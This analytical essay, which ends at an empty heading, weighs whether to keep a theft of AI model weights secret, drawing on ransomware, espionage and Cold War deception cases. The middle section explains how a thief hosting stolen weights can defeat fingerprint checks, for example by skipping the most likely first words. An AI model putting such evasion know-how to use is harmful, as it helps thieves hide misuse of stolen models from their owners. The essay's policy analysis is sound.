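Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key that unlocks them. Just before the Fourth of July in 2021, REvil, a gang based in Russia, attacked Kaseya, whose software other firms use to manage computers. The attack reached 54 of Kaseya's direct clients and, through them, between 800 and 1,500 businesses. REvil asked for $70 million for a master key.

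The FBI had gained access to REvil's servers after the gang attacked the meat company JBS, and it obtained the decryption key very soon after the Kaseya attack. It then withheld the key for nearly three weeks. Schneier on Security's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* quotes the Washington Post as saying that the bureau was planning an operation against the gang and did not want to tip it off. Other agencies agreed with the delay, and a government assessment had found the harm less severe than officials first feared. Analysts estimated that releasing the key immediately could have saved victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars in recovery costs.

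The operation never took place. About two weeks after the attack, REvil took all its public sites offline before the FBI had acted against it, as The Hill's *FBI withheld decryption key for Kaseya ransomware attack for three weeks* reported. The bureau gave Kaseya the key on 21 July, according to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*, and by then the company did not know how many of its 54 clients could still use it. According to CPO Magazine, Kaseya's announcement that it had the key came more than a week after the gang vanished. The FBI therefore seems to have kept the key secret after its reason for doing so had gone. However, iTnews' *US Feds sat on REvil decryption key for three weeks* noted that the gang's absence was temporary, and the FBI may have hoped to catch it on its return. In September the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to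 the FBI's director about the matter.

A decryption key is most useful in the first days, before victims rebuild their systems from backups or pay the ransom, so it became less useful to them each day the FBI waited. The benefit of waiting depended on the gang staying where it was until the FBI was ready, which the FBI could not control.

### Hive: help in secret

A year later the FBI had similar access to another gang, the Hive ransomware group, and used it differently. In late July 2022 agents got into the control panel that Hive used to run its attacks, and they stayed until January 2023. The Record's *We hacked the hackers* reported that the access let agents identify victims and offer decryption keys to more than 1,300 of them. According to Engadget, over 300 of the keys went to organisations that Hive was then extorting, and more than 1,000 to earlier victims.

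On the night of 25 January 2023 the FBI, working with German and Dutch police, seized the gang's servers and websites. Garland (2023) described the network as dismantled in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive*. Tucker and Bajak (2023) wrote more cautiously in *We hacked the hackers* that it was at least temporarily dismantled, and officials announced no arrests that day.

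*U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* (US Department of Justice, 2023) puts the saving to victims at $130 million. That is the amount Hive demanded, and some victims would presumably have refused to pay or bargained the price down, so the actual saving was probably smaller. Watching Hive instead of stopping it also let the gang attack new targets for another half a year, and each of them lost the use of its files until a decryption key arrived. A key also can't undo the theft of data that a gang copied before encrypting it.

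Even so, the FBI watched for about six months and helped victims throughout without Hive noticing. This was probably partly because a victim with a decryption key looks much like one with good backups. Ransomware gangs expect some victims not to pay, so a few hundred refusals over several months would not necessarily alarm them.

### A. Q. Khan: a thief allowed to leave

A. Q. Khan, later the father of Pakistan's nuclear programme, worked on uranium enrichment centrifuges in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor to Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enterprise. He had unsupervised access for 16 days to advanced German designs that he was translating into Dutch, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He left for Pakistan in December 1975. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction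 because of procedural mistakes.

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, told Dutch radio that the authorities could have arrested A. Q. Khan in 1975, when Lubbers was economy minister, but the CIA asked them not to. He summarised the Americans' reasoning as "Let him go, we will follow him and get more information", according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. He said the Dutch backed off again in 1986, also at the CIA's request. Khan's network later sold nuclear technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

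There are several reasons to be careful with this account. Lubbers was speaking thirty years after the first event, about a failure by governments in which he had served, and his story shifted much of the blame to Washington. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) gives his dates for the two requests as 1975 and 1986, while the Carnegie Endowment puts them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The New York Times had published a similar claim in December 2004, so Lubbers may have been confirming it from his own knowledge or repeating a familiar story. Rediff reported that the US State Department declined to comment. Simple negligence might also explain what happened, without any CIA involvement. Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a statement by a campaign group, blamed laxity and raised deliberate inaction only as a possibility.

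Some evidence does support Lubbers's claim. The judge who had sentenced Khan found that his court files had disappeared, and according to Dawn she said that after hearing Lubbers she thought she understood why. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) still called for an inquiry. The claim is plausible but unproven.

It is even harder to say what watching Khan produced. *The Khan Affair*, a 1980 cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reports that diplomats had identified the Dutch supplier of 6,500 specially hardened tubes. But they were following up a Dutch government report to parliament, which suggests ordinary diplomatic work more than surveillance of Khan.

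### The condition that separates Hive from OPM

| Case | What the watchers learned | Losses during the watch | Secret help for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014 | Which files the first intruder wanted | System manuals; a second intruder also got in unseen | OPM could have strengthened its logins, but did so too late |
| Kaseya, 2021 | The master key | Nearly three weeks of recovery costs | The FBI feared that it would warn the gang |
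| Hive, 2022–23 | The victims' identities and their keys | New attacks, whose victims could get keys | Yes, for more than 1,300 victims |
| Khan, 1975 onwards (if Lubbers is right) | Little that is public | Centrifuge technology, which later spread to other states | None, since nobody could recall the designs |

The Hive case differs from OPM because the FBI could undo the harm while it watched. The FBI had a wide view of the gang's activity from inside its control panel, where Hive's own records listed the victims. It could privately give each victim a decryption key without the gang noticing anything unusual. OPM could see only its own badly logged network. It saw one intruder, assumed he was the only one, and had no way to recover documents he had copied.

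The Kaseya attack shows that access to a gang's servers is not enough to help every victim secretly. The FBI had access to REvil's servers and a working decryption key, much as it later did with Hive. But the attack had hit up to 1,500 organisations through one company, and if they had all recovered at once, REvil would have known why. The FBI could perhaps have helped a few hospitals quietly.

These four cases are a small and probably skewed sample. The Justice Department publicised Hive because it had gone well, and Congress investigated OPM because it had gone badly. A successful watch that is still running would not be in the public record.

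### Watching a thief who has the weights

A weight theft is more like the OPM breach than the Hive case, because the copying itself does the harm and no decryption key can undo it. OPM watched X1 for 68 days. At the speed Brown and colleagues estimated for heavily compressed weights, a thief could copy a whole frontier model more than five times in that period. A developer could safely watch a thief who was still copying only if it was sure it could see every route and could keep the weights from leaving without alerting him, for example by slowing the connection so that it looked like congestion. It would have reason to doubt that it could see every route, because OPM missed X2 while it was watching X1.

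OPM did set a limit, evicting X1 when he came near the most important files. A developer could likewise cut the connection as soon as anyone began to read the weights in bulk, but this would protect the model only from a thief the developer was watching.

Once the copy has left, watching the thief no longer risks losing that file, and a government that can see into his systems has more reason to stay quiet. But the thief still has the copy, and watching helps only if the government can act on what it sees, as the FBI did, without revealing how it knew. For some uses of a stolen model it probably could. If the thief were using the model to find flaws in widely used software, the government could report them to the software's makers, who release fixes all the time. If he were short of chips, customs officers could stop a shipment under existing export rules. There is no obvious way to act covertly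 when the thief uses the model to design weapons or train a better model, since that work happens inside his own laboratories. A government might then try to feed him false material, but that takes much more than watching.

The Khan case suggests that watching a thief is more useful when he still has to buy what he needs, because each purchase gives the government another chance to slow him down. Pakistan began buying centrifuge components from European suppliers in August 1975 and needed many more in the following years, so anyone following the programme had repeated chances to block a purchase. But a thief who already has enough chips and engineers can run stolen weights within days.

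A thief can also pass the weights on. Khan's network supplied three other countries, and weights are far easier to hand over than centrifuges. A government that saw the thief preparing to send the file to an ally of the thief or a criminal group would have to choose between stopping the transfer, which might reveal the surveillance, and allowing a second copy that it might not be able to track.

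## Protecting the source that revealed the theft

The second counterintelligence reason for keeping a weight theft secret is to protect sources and methods, meaning the people, intercepts and techniques that intelligence services rely on for information. This reason applies when a state discovers the theft by spying on the thief, and it can last for decades after the thief has finished copying. Before a service reveals or acts on what it knows, it makes a gain/loss assessment, which weighs what that would achieve against the intelligence it would lose.

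### What the thief can work out

If a government announces that a stolen model reached a particular laboratory on 3 March, the thief will ask how the government knew. He can rule out the victim's logs, because they record the file leaving the network but not where it ended up. That leaves any server the file passed through, the laboratory's own machines and messages, and the people who knew of the delivery. If the laboratory changed its codes on 10 March and the announcement includes nothing from after that date, he will suspect that someone was reading messages sent in the old codes. He would learn much less from a statement that the weights left the company's network on 1 March, since ordinary monitoring could have detected that.

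Several announcements together can expose a source that no single one would. Suppose an agent is one of 200 people in the laboratory, and over a year the government publishes three facts, each known to him and 29 colleagues. If each fact's 29 colleagues were a random selection, an average of only 0.6 innocent people would have known all three. In a real laboratory the same senior people know most things, so more of them would have known all three, but a security officer could still narrow the search by comparing the lists of who knew each fact.

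The best research on these trade-offs concerns hacking. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) sets out what a state should consider before it names a culprit. An accusation may show the adversary what the accuser can see, and one agency may accuse a group that an allied agency is still following. But an accusation may also help the accuser, because a group that is struggling to clean up and find out how it was caught may expose more of itself. A government can also publish the techniques it has most trouble detecting, so that the group switches to ones it detects more easily. Egloff and Smeets call this advanced tradecraft, and it requires a government to coordinate everything it uses to watch the group.

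What an announcement costs depends on how the defenders noticed the theft. The following table is an inference from other kinds of espionage.

| How the defenders noticed | What an announcement gives away | Can the thief close the channel? | How hard is it to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's network monitoring | That the company can spot this kind of traffic | Yes, by using another route or copying more slowly | Fairly easy, since the company can add new monitoring |
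| Traces left by an insider | That his access or behaviour looked wrong | Partly, by dropping him and preparing the next one better | Fairly easy, since the company keeps access records on everyone |
| A state spying on the thief | That a person, message or machine close to him is giving him away | Yes, if he finds it | Very hard, and a new agent may take years to recruit |
| The stolen model's answers | That the developer can test for its own model | Often, by filtering the answers or retraining the model | Hard, since the developer cannot add marks to a copy it does not hold |

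Protecting the source is a weak reason for silence in the first two cases once the thief has lost access. The thief should already assume that an AI company keeps logs, and the company can announce the theft without revealing how it detected it. The reason is strongest when a state has been spying on the thief, because the thief's government may imprison or kill an agent it identifies.

### Recognising a stolen model by its answers

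Model fingerprinting means identifying a model by traits in what it writes. The developer sends prepared questions to a service it suspects of running its model and checks whether the answers match. The developer may have trained the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, or searched for questions that only its own model answers in a particular way. A match on a secret question can be better evidence of theft than a general resemblance, because someone who distilled the model would probably never have asked that question.

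The method has worked against people who made little effort to hide. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) mentions Llama3-V, a model released in 2024 without credit to the model it was derived from. Outsiders identified its origin by prompting it, and its makers withdrew it.

Nasery and colleagues then tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against an opponent who does try to hide. They assumed he has the weights, offers the model to the public and knows how the scheme works, but does not know the secret questions. For eight schemes, all of the developer's questions failed to identify the model. For the other two, the failure rates were 94% and 65%, and the model lost little of its usefulness to ordinary customers. Even at a 65% failure rate, a developer who asks ten questions has about a 99% chance that at least one will work, if each question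 fails independently.

One attack by Nasery and colleagues works because a model gives an unusually high probability to an answer it has memorised. The host makes the software skip the most likely words at the start of each reply. If the secret question were "What is the capital of France?", the most likely first words might be "Paris", "paris" and "The". With the first two blocked, the reply could begin "The capital is", which still helps a customer but fails a check that requires "Paris" to come first. A developer can accept looser matches, and the researchers used stronger attacks against those.

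Other experiments look better for the developer. *KinGuard* (2026) introduces a fingerprint that still identified a model nearly 100% of the time after the researchers had merged it with another model, while further training completely erased an older scheme called Chain&Hash. People merge and further train models for ordinary reasons, however, so the result is weaker evidence about a thief who sets out to defeat the test. *SELF* (2025) found that a fingerprint computed from the weights still matched a model that had been retrained so heavily that it no longer worked well. But like a forensic watermark, this kind of fingerprint can be read only from the thief's file, so a government that had spied on him to get the file would still have a source to protect.

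Publishing the secret questions as proof would let the thief train the model to answer them differently. Holding some back would only partly help, because the attacks that Nasery and colleagues tested do not require knowing the questions. Announcing that the developer had recognised its model by its answers would give the thief a reason to use such attacks. The developer might then be unable to tell where else the model was in use. It could still search its own copy for other identifying traits, but it could not add new ones to the thief's copy.

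This argument for silence applies only when the thief offers the model to outsiders and has not thought of fingerprints. A careful thief will filter the model's answers from the start, and one who uses the model only inside a ministry never gives the developer a chance to query it.

### Venona

The longest well-documented case of a government protecting a source is Venona, the American codeword for the reading of Soviet cables from the 1940s. NSA's *Venona Story*, a history by Robert Benson, describes how the codebreaking worked. US Army codebreakers began studying the cables in February 1943 at Arlington Hall in Virginia. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad that sender and receiver shared. This cipher is unbreakable if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviet centre that made the pads had apparently repeated some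 pages. The codebreakers used the repeats to remove the random numbers, and then had to reconstruct the codebook.

In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, a linguist on the project, read a two-year-old message listing leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. The cables used cover names for agents, so the FBI had to identify them from details such as their jobs and journeys. By the summer of 1949 the investigators had concluded that the cover names CHARLES and REST both referred to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and was now a senior scientist at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre.

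The FBI could not use the cables in court. Hatch (2022) writes that the bureau had to treat them as "starter kits" for finding evidence it could use openly, and that its director, J. Edgar Hoover, accepted this condition. Fuchs denied spying when the British questioned him, and according to Spartacus Educational's *Venona Project* they did not have enough evidence to charge him. After repeated interviews with an investigator, Jim Skardon, he confessed in late January 1950. Prosecutors could use the confession in court without explaining why Skardon had gone to Harwell, and the court found Fuchs guilty. The public account, which Moscow could also follow, was that he had confessed under questioning.

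This depended on Fuchs confessing. The Venona cables also exposed Theodore Hall, another physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, but he did not confess and prosecutors never charged him. The problem also arose outside Venona. After a year-long study, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 1978 that espionage sometimes went unpunished because investigators feared that pursuing a case further would disclose more secrets.

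#### Why the cables stayed out of court

Protecting the source was only one reason for keeping the Venona cables out of court. In February 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, considered whether prosecutors could use them. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, a sceptical review of a book on Venona, quotes his memo. Belmont wanted to keep Moscow from learning how much the Americans had read, but he also expected defence lawyers to object that the cables were hearsay. He thought they were weak evidence too, because they were full of gaps and the codebreakers might later revise almost any translation.

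In Belmont's example, the FBI first identified the agent ANTENNA as Joseph Weichbrod, who was about the right age, had a communist background and a wife called Ethel, and had attended the right college and worked for the Army's Signal Corps at the right base. It later established that ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg, whose wife was also called Ethel. The message that had pointed to Weichbrod turned out, in its final translation, to be about a third man, whom ANTENNA had suggested as a recruit.

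In his memo, Belmont justified secrecy both as a way to hide the government's success from the Russians and because the evidence might not have held up. The Nation regards the first reason, which was the official explanation, as a cover story for the second, but that probably goes too far. The memo shows that a real need to protect a source can also spare a government from having its evidence tested.

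#### What Moscow knew

Moscow learned of Venona early. A Soviet agent, Bill Weisband, worked in Arlington Hall's Russian section from 1945 until his arrest in 1950. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer spying for Moscow, regularly received summaries of the translations while posted to Washington from 1949 to 1951. The Americans nevertheless kept Venona secret until July 1995.

The Americans still had reason to keep their codebreaking secret after Moscow had been warned, because the Soviets could not take back cables that had already been copied and did not know which ones the Americans could read. According to the NSA history, the codebreakers could read 49% of the messages that the KGB, the Soviet spy agency, sent from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8% of those from 1942. Publishing the translations would have shown Moscow which of its agents were in danger, and American and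 allied services were still following leads from the translations in the late 1970s. Philby's summaries must have given away part of this, but he lost his access in 1951 and the codebreakers kept solving messages for decades.

#### What the secrecy cost

Venona was also kept secret from parts of the US government. The CIA was not officially briefed on it until 1953, after Philby had left Washington. The Nation cites evidence from a book by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan that President Truman was probably never told.

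The public also had to argue about Soviet spying without the best evidence. In 1948 the former Soviet agent Elizabeth Bentley accused American officials of spying, and the country split over whether to believe her, though the cables confirmed much of what she said. Benson and Warner (1996) note in *Venona* that for almost 30 years the public heard virtually nothing about the programme except Bentley's stray remark that an aide to President Roosevelt had learned the Americans were close to breaking the Russian code. Publishing the cables earlier would have let outsiders start checking the accusations, although it would not have settled every case, as Weichbrod's example shows.

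### A secret that belongs to an ally

Sometimes the source belongs to another country. *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (October 2017), a New York Times article reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, reports that Israeli intelligence broke into the network of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software, in 2014. From inside the network, the Israelis watched Russian government hackers use the antivirus software to search customers' computers for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Some 400 million people used the software, as did about two dozen American government agencies. The hackers had stolen classified documents that an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, had improperly kept on his home computer.

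The Israelis told the NSA and gave it screenshots. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products within 90 days. It said publicly that the Russian government could exploit the software's broad access to files. The order drew heavily on the Israeli intelligence, but the public learned that only in October, from anonymous officials.

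By then Israel had probably lost its access to Kaspersky, which had found the intruders in mid-2015 and published a report on them. The report did not name Israel but pointed to similarities with an earlier attack that researchers had linked to the makers of Stuxnet, a US-Israeli cyberweapon. There was still something to protect, because Russia may not have known what the Israelis had seen while they were inside, or that they had told Washington. It is unclear whether this is why federal agencies kept the software for so long, since officials also spent months discussing how it worked and what ties the company had to the Kremlin.

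Intelligence services usually share secrets on the understanding that the recipient will not pass them on or publish them without permission. One reason is that publication can affect the two countries differently. If Washington had published the screenshots in 2015, it would have gained a strong public case against the software, while Israel would have had to deal with Russia's response and any loss of access. Washington also could not have made a proper gain/loss assessment, because it would not have known everything Israel was using that access for. A country that publishes an ally's secret without permission can expect the ally to share less in the future.

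The same rule would apply if an ally's agent saw stolen weights arrive in a laboratory and the ally told Washington. Washington might need the ally's permission even to warn the company they were stolen from. The ally might allow only a vague warning, such as a suggestion to check a particular server, and the company might not treat that as urgent.

### Ways round the problem

A government can look for separate evidence that it can publish. Fuchs's confession served this purpose. After a weight theft, the government could tell the developer which weeks of its logs to examine. If the developer found the copying there, it could announce the discovery as its own, and the thief would have an ordinary explanation for how he was caught. The logs must still exist, and they must show everything in the announcement, because the thief will compare the two. Finding separate evidence can also take time.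 Fuchs confessed about half a year after he was identified.

Egloff and Smeets point out that several organisations often track the same hackers without knowing it. For example, a Canadian intelligence agency and Kaspersky were both following the same French espionage operation. If a company publishes its findings first, a government that had reached the same conclusion by secret means can cite them. But the government then loses control of the timing, and the company's report may be vaguer or less accurate than what the government knows.

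Governments can also publish a sanitised report that leaves out details pointing to the source. This works fairly well as a warning, because other developers mostly need to know which flaw the thief used, which servers he worked from and what his tools look like. Egloff and Smeets argue that the more of this technical detail a government publishes, the more it helps victims recognise and block the same methods. But the report may convince few people about who did it, because sceptics want evidence such as the intercepted message or the agent's account, which it has to leave out.

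In the Kaspersky order, the department avoided the problem by relying on the publicly known fact that antivirus software reads the files on a computer, so it did not need to mention what the Israelis had seen. A government that knew of a weight theft could similarly cite a general threat and order all frontier developers to tighten their security, although a sudden order might make the thief suspicious.

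The last option is to name a culprit and offer no proof. The Obama administration would not do even that after the OPM breach, partly because it did not want to hint at how it knew. By contrast, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies publicly accused six China-based companies of distilling American models. But those companies had misused the developers' own services, so the developers could see much of the evidence themselves.

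### The price in credibility

People believe an accusation without proof only as far as they trust the accuser. Egloff and Smeets note that outsiders cannot observe how good a state is at attribution. Outsiders can judge only by its record, which is one reason a successful, high-profile case can build a state's credibility. Attackers also often dispute the accusations against them.

An unproven accusation should persuade a neutral listener only to the extent that the government is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. A listener who starts at even odds, and thinks the government is ten times as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false, should end up about 91% sure. If the listener thinks it is only twice as likely, that figure drops to 67%. A government that accuses a foreign rival of stealing an American model will probably meet considerable doubt,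 because its companies compete with that rival, which gives it a commercial motive to make the charge.

Kaspersky's response shows how a dispute over secret evidence can drag on. The company denied any part in the Russian operation and asked for verifiable information so it could investigate. It later said, as Fortune (2017) reported, that it had obtained NSA code in 2014, deleted it at the chief executive's request, and found no evidence that any spies other than the Israelis had hacked the company. It suggested that someone else could have taken the tools through a back door on the American's computer. The public had no way to settle the matter, because the officials were anonymous and the company had a stake in the outcome.

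Governments could reduce this problem by letting outsiders check more of the evidence. According to the University of Oxford's *Florian Egloff Publishes on the Public Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, Egloff has argued that public attributions often lack transparency and verifiability, and that trust in them requires international institutions. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* calls for "reasonable transparency" from states, which means justifying an accusation without disclosing everything. Neither approach would help much when the only evidence is an agent's word, because telling an international body who he is would not make him safer. But a government does not always need to convince the public. If it only wants a few allies to block chip sales to the thief, it may be enough to show them the evidence privately, provided they own the source or are willing to protect it.

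### No natural end date

The main objection to this reason for silence is that it has no clear end, and outsiders cannot tell when it no longer applies. The need to avoid tipping off a thief mostly ends when the defenders evict him, but no similar event marks when a source stops needing protection. The Venona programme closed in October 1980, when the cables were more than 30 years old. About a year later, an NSA security officer offered to write its history in his spare time, and his superiors refused because the subject was too sensitive. An internal NSA document records that he got permission only in 1991. According to the History News Network, the 1995 release happened largely because Senator Moynihan pressed for it.

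People outside an intelligence service cannot tell whether it is staying silent to protect a living agent, to avoid embarrassment or out of habit. The people who control the source are best placed to judge whether secrecy is still needed, but they will tend to be too cautious, because they are blamed if publication exposes the source and seldom blamed if the secret is kept too long. Legislators with security clearances can check some of these decisions, but only if they know there is something to ask about.

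The objection is strongest when the source is technical and old. A company that caught a thief by watching its network can usually say so once it has changed its monitoring. A code matters less each year after the thief stops using it, although Venona shows that old messages can still expose people. It is harder to set a date for disclosure when the source is an agent. He may be in danger for as long as he lives within reach of the government he betrayed, and people the service later tries to recruit will want to know how it treated him.

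## Using silence to deceive the thief

The third counterintelligence reason for keeping a weight theft secret is that a government can try to deceive a thief who suspects nothing. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) uses a distinction from Bell and Whaley, two writers on military deception, between hiding what is real and showing what is false. Silence only hides that the government has found the theft. To show the thief something false, the government must also get false material to him.

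The developer cannot alter the copy the thief already has. It can mislead him only through what he collects afterwards, such as later versions of the model, research notes, software, or the answers its service gives to accounts he controls. There is no public record of a government doing this after a weight theft. The evidence comes from a Cold War operation, experiments on hackers, and recent American advice on distillation.

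### What a deception needs

The cases suggest four conditions.

1. The thief keeps collecting after the defenders have found him.
2. He trusts what he collects.
3. He cannot test it cheaply.
4. He acts on it.

A thief who has copied a whole frontier model can run it without coming back, but models go out of date quickly, so he will probably return for the next one. Defenders normally evict an intruder, though, which closes the route they could use to feed him false material. If they leave it open, they run the same risk as OPM did.

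The thief is likely to trust stolen material because its owner seems to have tried to keep it from him. This trust is the condition for deception that depends most on secrecy, because a warning would destroy it.

Faulty weights are hard to use for deception mainly because the thief can test them quickly. Anyone who holds a model can run it on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and compare its scores with those the developer has published, which takes hours or days. He can also compare a new file with the genuine model he stole earlier. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances might survive such tests, but it would also affect less of what he does with the model. Research notes are harder to check. If a note claims that a training method failed, he may need an expensive training run to verify it, although he can often try the method on a small model first.

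False notes hurt the thief when they lead him to waste something scarce, such as months of work on his best chips, but they do no harm if he never uses them. The deceiver would also want to know whether he believed the notes, so it would need to be able to watch what he does with them.

| Later material | How the thief could check it | Who else it might harm |
|---|---|---|
| A later version of the model | Run benchmarks and compare the scores with published ones | Anyone he passes it to |
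| Research notes | Repeat the experiments, starting with small ones | The developer's own researchers, if they read the notes |
| Software for training or running models | Read the code and try it on a model he knows | The developer's staff, and other users if the code spreads |
| Answers to accounts he controls | Ask the same questions through other accounts | Honest customers whom the developer wrongly suspects |

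### The Farewell operation

The best-known deception of a technology thief began with a Soviet officer's documents. Gus Weiss, an economist on the staff of President Reagan's National Security Council, came up with the deception and described it in *Duping the Soviets*, published in the CIA's journal in 1996.

In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. Its operating arm, Line X, put its own people into the Soviet delegations that toured American firms during the détente of the 1970s. About a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In March 1974 President Nixon prohibited the export of the most powerful computers to communist countries, so the Soviet Union had to build or steal them.

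A few American officials suspected an organised campaign but could not prove it. When the Commerce Department discovered that Line X was buying an embargoed computer through a dummy company, officials intercepted the shipping container, replaced the computer with sandbags and enclosed a rude note. This stopped one purchase but also revealed to the KGB that the Americans had noticed.

The proof came from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a 53-year-old engineer who evaluated the material Directorate T collected. He photographed some 4,000 KGB documents for French intelligence, which gave him the codename Farewell. According to Oleson (2024), a Frenchman named Prévost, who had ties to France's counterespionage service, had once helped Vetrov hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials. In July 1981 President Mitterrand told Reagan about the source and offered to share the intelligence.

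The documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Line X had already obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for, and the documents showed what it still wanted.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the Americans supply the items on this shopping list in versions that would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey and Reagan both liked the idea. The CIA and the Pentagon ran the programme with the FBI, and American companies helped to prepare the goods. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft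 and space defence.

The operation met the four conditions unusually well. Line X had a list of orders to fill, so it would keep collecting. It believed the Americans didn't know it was getting the goods. The Soviet Union trailed the West by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics, and Weiss describes its quality control as poor, so its engineers were poorly equipped to find a hidden fault in a Western chip. Its factories and armed forces needed the goods and used them. A state able to steal and run a frontier model would probably have engineers who can test one, which would make it harder to deceive.

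#### How much of the story is documented

Weiss had a stake in the story, and he does not quantify the damage. He writes that the programme "was never detected", which is difficult to know and hard to reconcile with what happened to Vetrov. At about the time Weiss met Casey, Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park. Investigators discovered that he had been spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983. From then on, if not earlier, the KGB had reason to think that the West had seen its list of the technology it wanted.

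Casey also sent his deputy to Europe to tell NATO governments about Line X. This led to the expulsion or compromise of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Weiss counts both the deception and the expulsions as successes, but expulsions undermine deception. An expelled officer can no longer carry flawed goods home, and the KGB would infer from two hundred losses that someone had betrayed it. Weiss does not say how long the Soviets had been receiving flawed goods before the expulsions.

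The most famous part of the story, a huge explosion in Siberia supposedly caused by CIA computer sabotage that Weiss engineered, is also the least well supported. The claim appears in a column by William Safire, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2004). Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration. Weiss's own article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline, but no explosion and no sabotaged software. He may have had to leave out details that were still secret in 1996, but if he was eager to show that his plan had worked, he had good reason to mention an explosion if he could. The programme of flawed goods is supported by a participant's signed account, but the explosion should not count as evidence of what deception can do.

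### Does deception need secrecy?

Weiss thought the plan could not fail even if a double agent betrayed it, because the suspicious Soviets would then question and reject everything Line X collected. If he was right, a government could gain something from deception without keeping it secret. Researchers have disagreed about whether this is true of deceiving hackers. One survey concluded that hidden deception works significantly better than deception the attacker knows about, while others argued that an attacker who expects traps will suspect them everywhere.

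Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed an experiment for *The Tularosa Study* that could test both views. The 139 participants were professional red teamers, who attack computer networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers analysed the results of 123, leaving out the others mostly because of faulty data or a session that started late.

Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but could not be broken into. The researchers told only some participants that there might be deception on the network. They randomly assigned participants to the four resulting conditions. The table shows how many successful break-ins participants reported and how many alerts they set off by using EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit,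 against real machines.

| Condition | Participants | Average break-ins reported | Average EternalBlue alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys sent 35% of their network packets to machines that did not matter, and all of them set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a break-in on a real machine. Six of them copied valuable files, compared with 13 of the participants who faced no decoys, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, it gives a combined average of 1.4 reported break-ins for the two decoy groups, which is lower than either group's average, perhaps because the researchers excluded outliers differently.

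The decoys worked even when participants knew there might be deception, and this group made the least progress on most measures. They hit their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not been warned, apparently because they went looking for the trick. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant reported, using the usual term for a trap machine.

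The warning was less effective without decoys, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect from it alone. Still, some people who faced no decoys blamed deception for their failures, and one complained of spending most of the day on false leads. The researchers suspect that the simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a nervous intruder might mistake for traps.

One result favours secrecy. Among participants who faced decoys, 22 who had not been warned tried to log in to one, compared with 11 who had been warned. The paper treats this as another sign of slowed progress, but it could equally mean that the warned participants trusted the decoys less. A defender who only wants to waste an intruder's time loses little from that distrust, but one who wants the intruder to steal false documents and believe them needs the intruder to trust the decoys.

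The setting also differed greatly from a state's theft of weights. The participants worked alone for one day with attack tools and risked nothing if caught. More than half said a typical job takes them a week or longer. *The Moonraker Study*, a related experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found that deception on individual computers stopped people from completing an assigned data theft and left them more confused and surprised, so the obstructing effect does not depend on one design. Neither experiment shows how a patient team would behave after months inside a network.

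The researchers told participants that there might be deception, but not that a defender had noticed them. A developer could likewise announce that it keeps decoys and false documents on its network without revealing that it has found a theft. Such general deception therefore gives a government little reason to hide a weight theft. Secrecy matters when the deception targets one thief, who must not learn that the defenders know about him or which items are false.

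### The advisory of September 2026

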